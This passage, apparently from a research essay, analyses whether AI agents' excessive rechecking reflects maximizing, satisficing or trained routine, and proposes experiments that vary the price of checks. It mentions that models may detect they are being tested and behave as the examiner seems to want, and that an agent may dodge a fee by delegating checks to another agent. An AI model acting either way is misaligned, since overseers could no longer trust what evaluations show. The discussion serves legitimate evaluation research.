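A satisficer can behave like the paperclip counter if its target is out of reach. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) simulated a rule that chooses repeatedly among eight options and settles on one whose average payoff reaches a target. When they set the target at the highest payoff the task allowed, which no option could average, the rule never settled and its losses kept growing. The losses were smaller when the rule could lower its target based on its results. An agent that insists on complete certainty could likewise check forever without maximizing anything.

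Not every satisficer ignores the price, however. One that wants a good enough score after fees may check more when the fee rises. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and the agent accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 80, starting with the plan that has the fewest checks:

| Plan | Chance of a right answer | Expected score, fee of 2 | Expected score, fee of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
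| No checks | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| One check | 85% | 83 | 79 |
| Two checks | 92% | 88 | 80 |

At a fee of 2 points, this satisficer makes one check, because that gives it 83 points and it only needs 80. At a fee of 6 points, one check no longer reaches 80, so it makes two. A maximizer makes two checks at both fees. A rise in checking is better evidence against maximizing than a fall, because by the earlier proof, no maximizer of score minus fees would check more at a higher price. But a rise doesn't prove satisficing, because a model that misuses the price, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with clarifying questions, can also check more when the price goes up.

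### How much would the agent have to mind an error?

A flat curve may only mean that the agent cares more about being right than the experimenter assumed. The prices it pays show how much more. If it pays $10 for a check that averts a 9% chance of error, and it is weighing costs, it must count an error as a loss of at least $10 / 0.09, or about $111. The general formula is:

implied loss ≥ price of the check / chance of error that the check averts

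Raising the price tightens this bound. If the agent still makes the check at $100, the implied loss is at least $1,111. If it then drops the check at $1,000, the implied loss is at most $11,111.

Repeated checks tighten the bound much faster. In the $50 example, each independent check averts about a tenth as much risk as the one before, so an agent that pays the same price for a later check must mind an error far more. The figures are rounded:

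| Check | Chance of error it averts | Implied loss at $10 a check | Implied loss at $1,000 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | $111 | $11,100 |
| Second | 1% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Fourth | 0.01% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Eighth | 0.000001% | $1 billion | $100 billion |

These figures assume that the agent agrees with the experimenter about the risks. If it thinks its work has a 50% chance of error, it should expect the first check to have a 45% chance of averting one, and paying $10 for that check implies a loss of only $22 from an error. But whatever the agent believes, the implied loss can't be less than the price of the check, because the chance of averting an error can't exceed 100%.

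When a task has a score, an implausible implied loss is easy to spot. If only 100 points are at stake, an agent that gives up 10 points to avoid a 9% chance of error is acting as if it could lose 111. Either it thinks an error is more likely than the experimenter does, or it checks for some reason besides the score.

Real work has no such ceiling. An agent that edits hospital software might reasonably count an error as a loss of millions, even in an exercise, if it isn't sure that the hospital is imaginary. The experimenter can then offer a second way to prevent the same error. Suppose the agent pays $1,000 for the first check, which implies a loss of at least $11,111. Suppose it also turns down a slower method of writing the fix that costs $50 and makes an error 5 percentage points less likely. Turning this down makes sense only if an error would cost it $1,000 or less. No single loss fits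 both choices, so if the agent understands both offers, high stakes can't explain its checking.

No experiment can distinguish an agent that puts an enormous but finite value on being right from one that would pay any price, since the experimenter can't raise the price forever. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because an agent willing to spend a billion dollars to prevent a small bug is a problem even if it would refuse to spend two billion.

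### A price can work as an instruction

A fall in checking can also mislead, because a model may check less without comparing the cost with the benefit. If a user mentions that each test costs 28 points, the model may take this as a request to run fewer tests and comply. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour fits this explanation, because once its prompt stated a price, it answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

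Even a sentence that doesn't mention a price can have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that it could also answer from its own knowledge, the model stopped searching earlier, often too early. On questions where the search tool recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. Two other small models hardly changed their behavior. Another version of the prompt offered a backup search tool, described as slower and costlier, and suggested using it when the main tool didn't help. When the main tool always failed, both Qwen3 models switched after the first useless result, so the mention of cost didn't prevent the switch.

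Mentioning a cost without charging it is a useful control, but it can't rule out that a model is only following hints. A fee of 28 points may sound like a stronger hint than a fee of 3, so such a model could still check less as the fee rises. One way to detect this is to multiply every number by 100, so that a right answer earns 10,000 points and a check costs 300 rather than 3. The trade-off is the same, so a weigher should behave exactly as before. Another way is to keep the fee at 28 points and raise the value of a right answer from 100 points to 1,000. A check that makes success 12 percentage points more likely is then worth 120 points, so a weigher runs it, while a model that is only trying to economize may skip it.

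A model may also detect that it is in an experiment. Coding agents don't normally lose points for running tests, so an unusual scoring rule could lead the model to change its behavior to fit what the examiner seems to want. The experimenter can state the price in a more ordinary form, such as a note in the project's guidelines about what each run of the test suite costs, and see whether the curve stays the same.

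These objections are weaker if the agent responds precisely to price. To imitate an agent that weighs costs, a model has to drop the least valuable checks first, each near its break-even price, which requires some idea of what each check is worth. A model that closely matches this pattern is therefore able to weigh costs, though it may not do so when nobody mentions them.

### When checks cost almost nothing

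An agent that responds to fees in an experiment might still check endlessly once checking is nearly free. The experiment needs fees high enough to change the agent's behavior, whereas Bostrom's machine has resources to spare.

When checks are good, the value-of-information agent in the $50 example makes at most nine of them, even at a price of one millionth of a cent. If each check caught only 1% of the remaining errors, the agent would make up to 169 checks at one cent each, and more than 600 at a hundredth of a cent. The paperclip machine's checks may be this poor, because a recount relies on the same sensors and memory that the machine doubts.

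However cheap the checks are, the agent's expected spending on them can't exceed $5, the most they could be worth in total. But the amount of resources it can use within that limit depends on how it values them. If it treats an hour of computing as costing a millionth of a cent, $5 buys 500 million hours. People may have much better uses for those hours, and charging a fee in points doesn't test whether the agent takes that into account. To test that, an experimenter would have to include resources that have no stated price but clearly matter to someone.

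*Can we just make it lazy?*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent's reluctance to spend effort won't last. It gives the example of a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand over all their work. A lazy superintelligence could do the same, or make itself less lazy, so "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." If this is right, an agent that avoids costly checks today might later build another that makes them.

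The argument is strongest for an agent that cares only about its own effort. An agent that counts all the resources a check uses, whoever runs it, saves nothing by delegating. Experimenters can study a small version of this now by charging an agent for its own test runs while letting it assign tests to a second agent for free. If it stops testing but has the second agent run just as many tests, it was avoiding the fee rather than trying to save the resources that checking uses. That result still wouldn't show what a far more capable system would do.

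### Is excess checking a drive or a routine?

It is hard to find anyone who argues outright that today's agents recheck their work because they are maximizers. The nearest claims are about other behaviour. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku simple tasks that lasted 100 steps, and concluded that "the failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers". In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. It earned one point for each unit it consumed, but if a quantity was more than ten units from its target, it lost ten points for each unit of the gap. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of one quantity by five units at a time. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target.

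The model was hardly maximizing the rewards it saw, although its behavior looks insatiable. Under the scoring rule, that step earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that a model can start copying its own recent actions, which fits the regular steps of five too. They say they make no claim about the underlying mechanism. Both models usually managed the task well when it had only one quantity.

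*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues more generally that systems built on optimization have permanent, structural failures that researchers often mistake for correctable effects of training. The paper is about whether such systems can follow norms, and its argument may not apply to checking. Gul and colleagues' small model dropped most of its routine searches when training penalized them, so at least that excess was correctable. A defender of the structural view could reply that the model was still optimizing, but for a different reward.

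*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for a trained routine. It examined the written reasoning of four models on maths problems, using GPT-5 to label each step. About 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed an earlier result. This high rate doesn't make the rechecks wasteful, because the first check in the $50 example also passes 91% of the time and is worth $4.50. Stronger evidence is that the models spent the largest share of their steps on reflection in one of the easier sets of problems. When Long and colleagues interrupted rechecks that seemed unnecessary based on past experience, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy.

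Training may produce such a routine even if the rechecks achieve little. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on examples full of reflection made a model's first answer more accurate but didn't teach it to correct mistakes. Rewarding right answers also doesn't necessarily teach a model when to stop. Search-R1 learned to search from such rewards, but Zhang and colleagues found that when its tool always failed, it searched until it ran out of actions on 45% of questions. At a given step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures than after a shorter one.

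The rechecks are also often shallow. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that prompting models to reflect more thoroughly fixed 69.3% of the cases in which they had failed to correct themselves. An agent that wanted a right answer no matter how much checking it took would have a reason to check that thoroughly without prompting, unless it didn't know how.

A lack of skill can also be mistaken for a motive. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied the opposite fault, in which models settle on promising options without exploring enough. It attributes this to "a competence gap" rather than a preference, though giving the models an explicit estimate of uncertainty only partly fixed the problem.

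The behaviour closest to that of Bostrom's machine appears in *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which models choose settings for physics simulations. Some models found settings that worked, then kept looking for the "optimal solution", even though their instructions said that every attempt added to the cost. The experts who reviewed the logs classed this as a misunderstanding of the instructions. A maximizer that ignored the cost would do the same, and we can't tell from the logs which explanation is correct.

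Changing the price could rule out some explanations for the extra attempts. If these models stop once another attempt costs more than a better solution could save, neither a drive to find the optimum at any price nor a fixed routine fully explains their behavior. If they continue even when the largest possible improvement would save less than the next attempt costs, they aren't weighing the stated cost. To distinguish a drive from a routine, the experimenter could then tell the models that their settings are already the best available, which would make further attempts useless.
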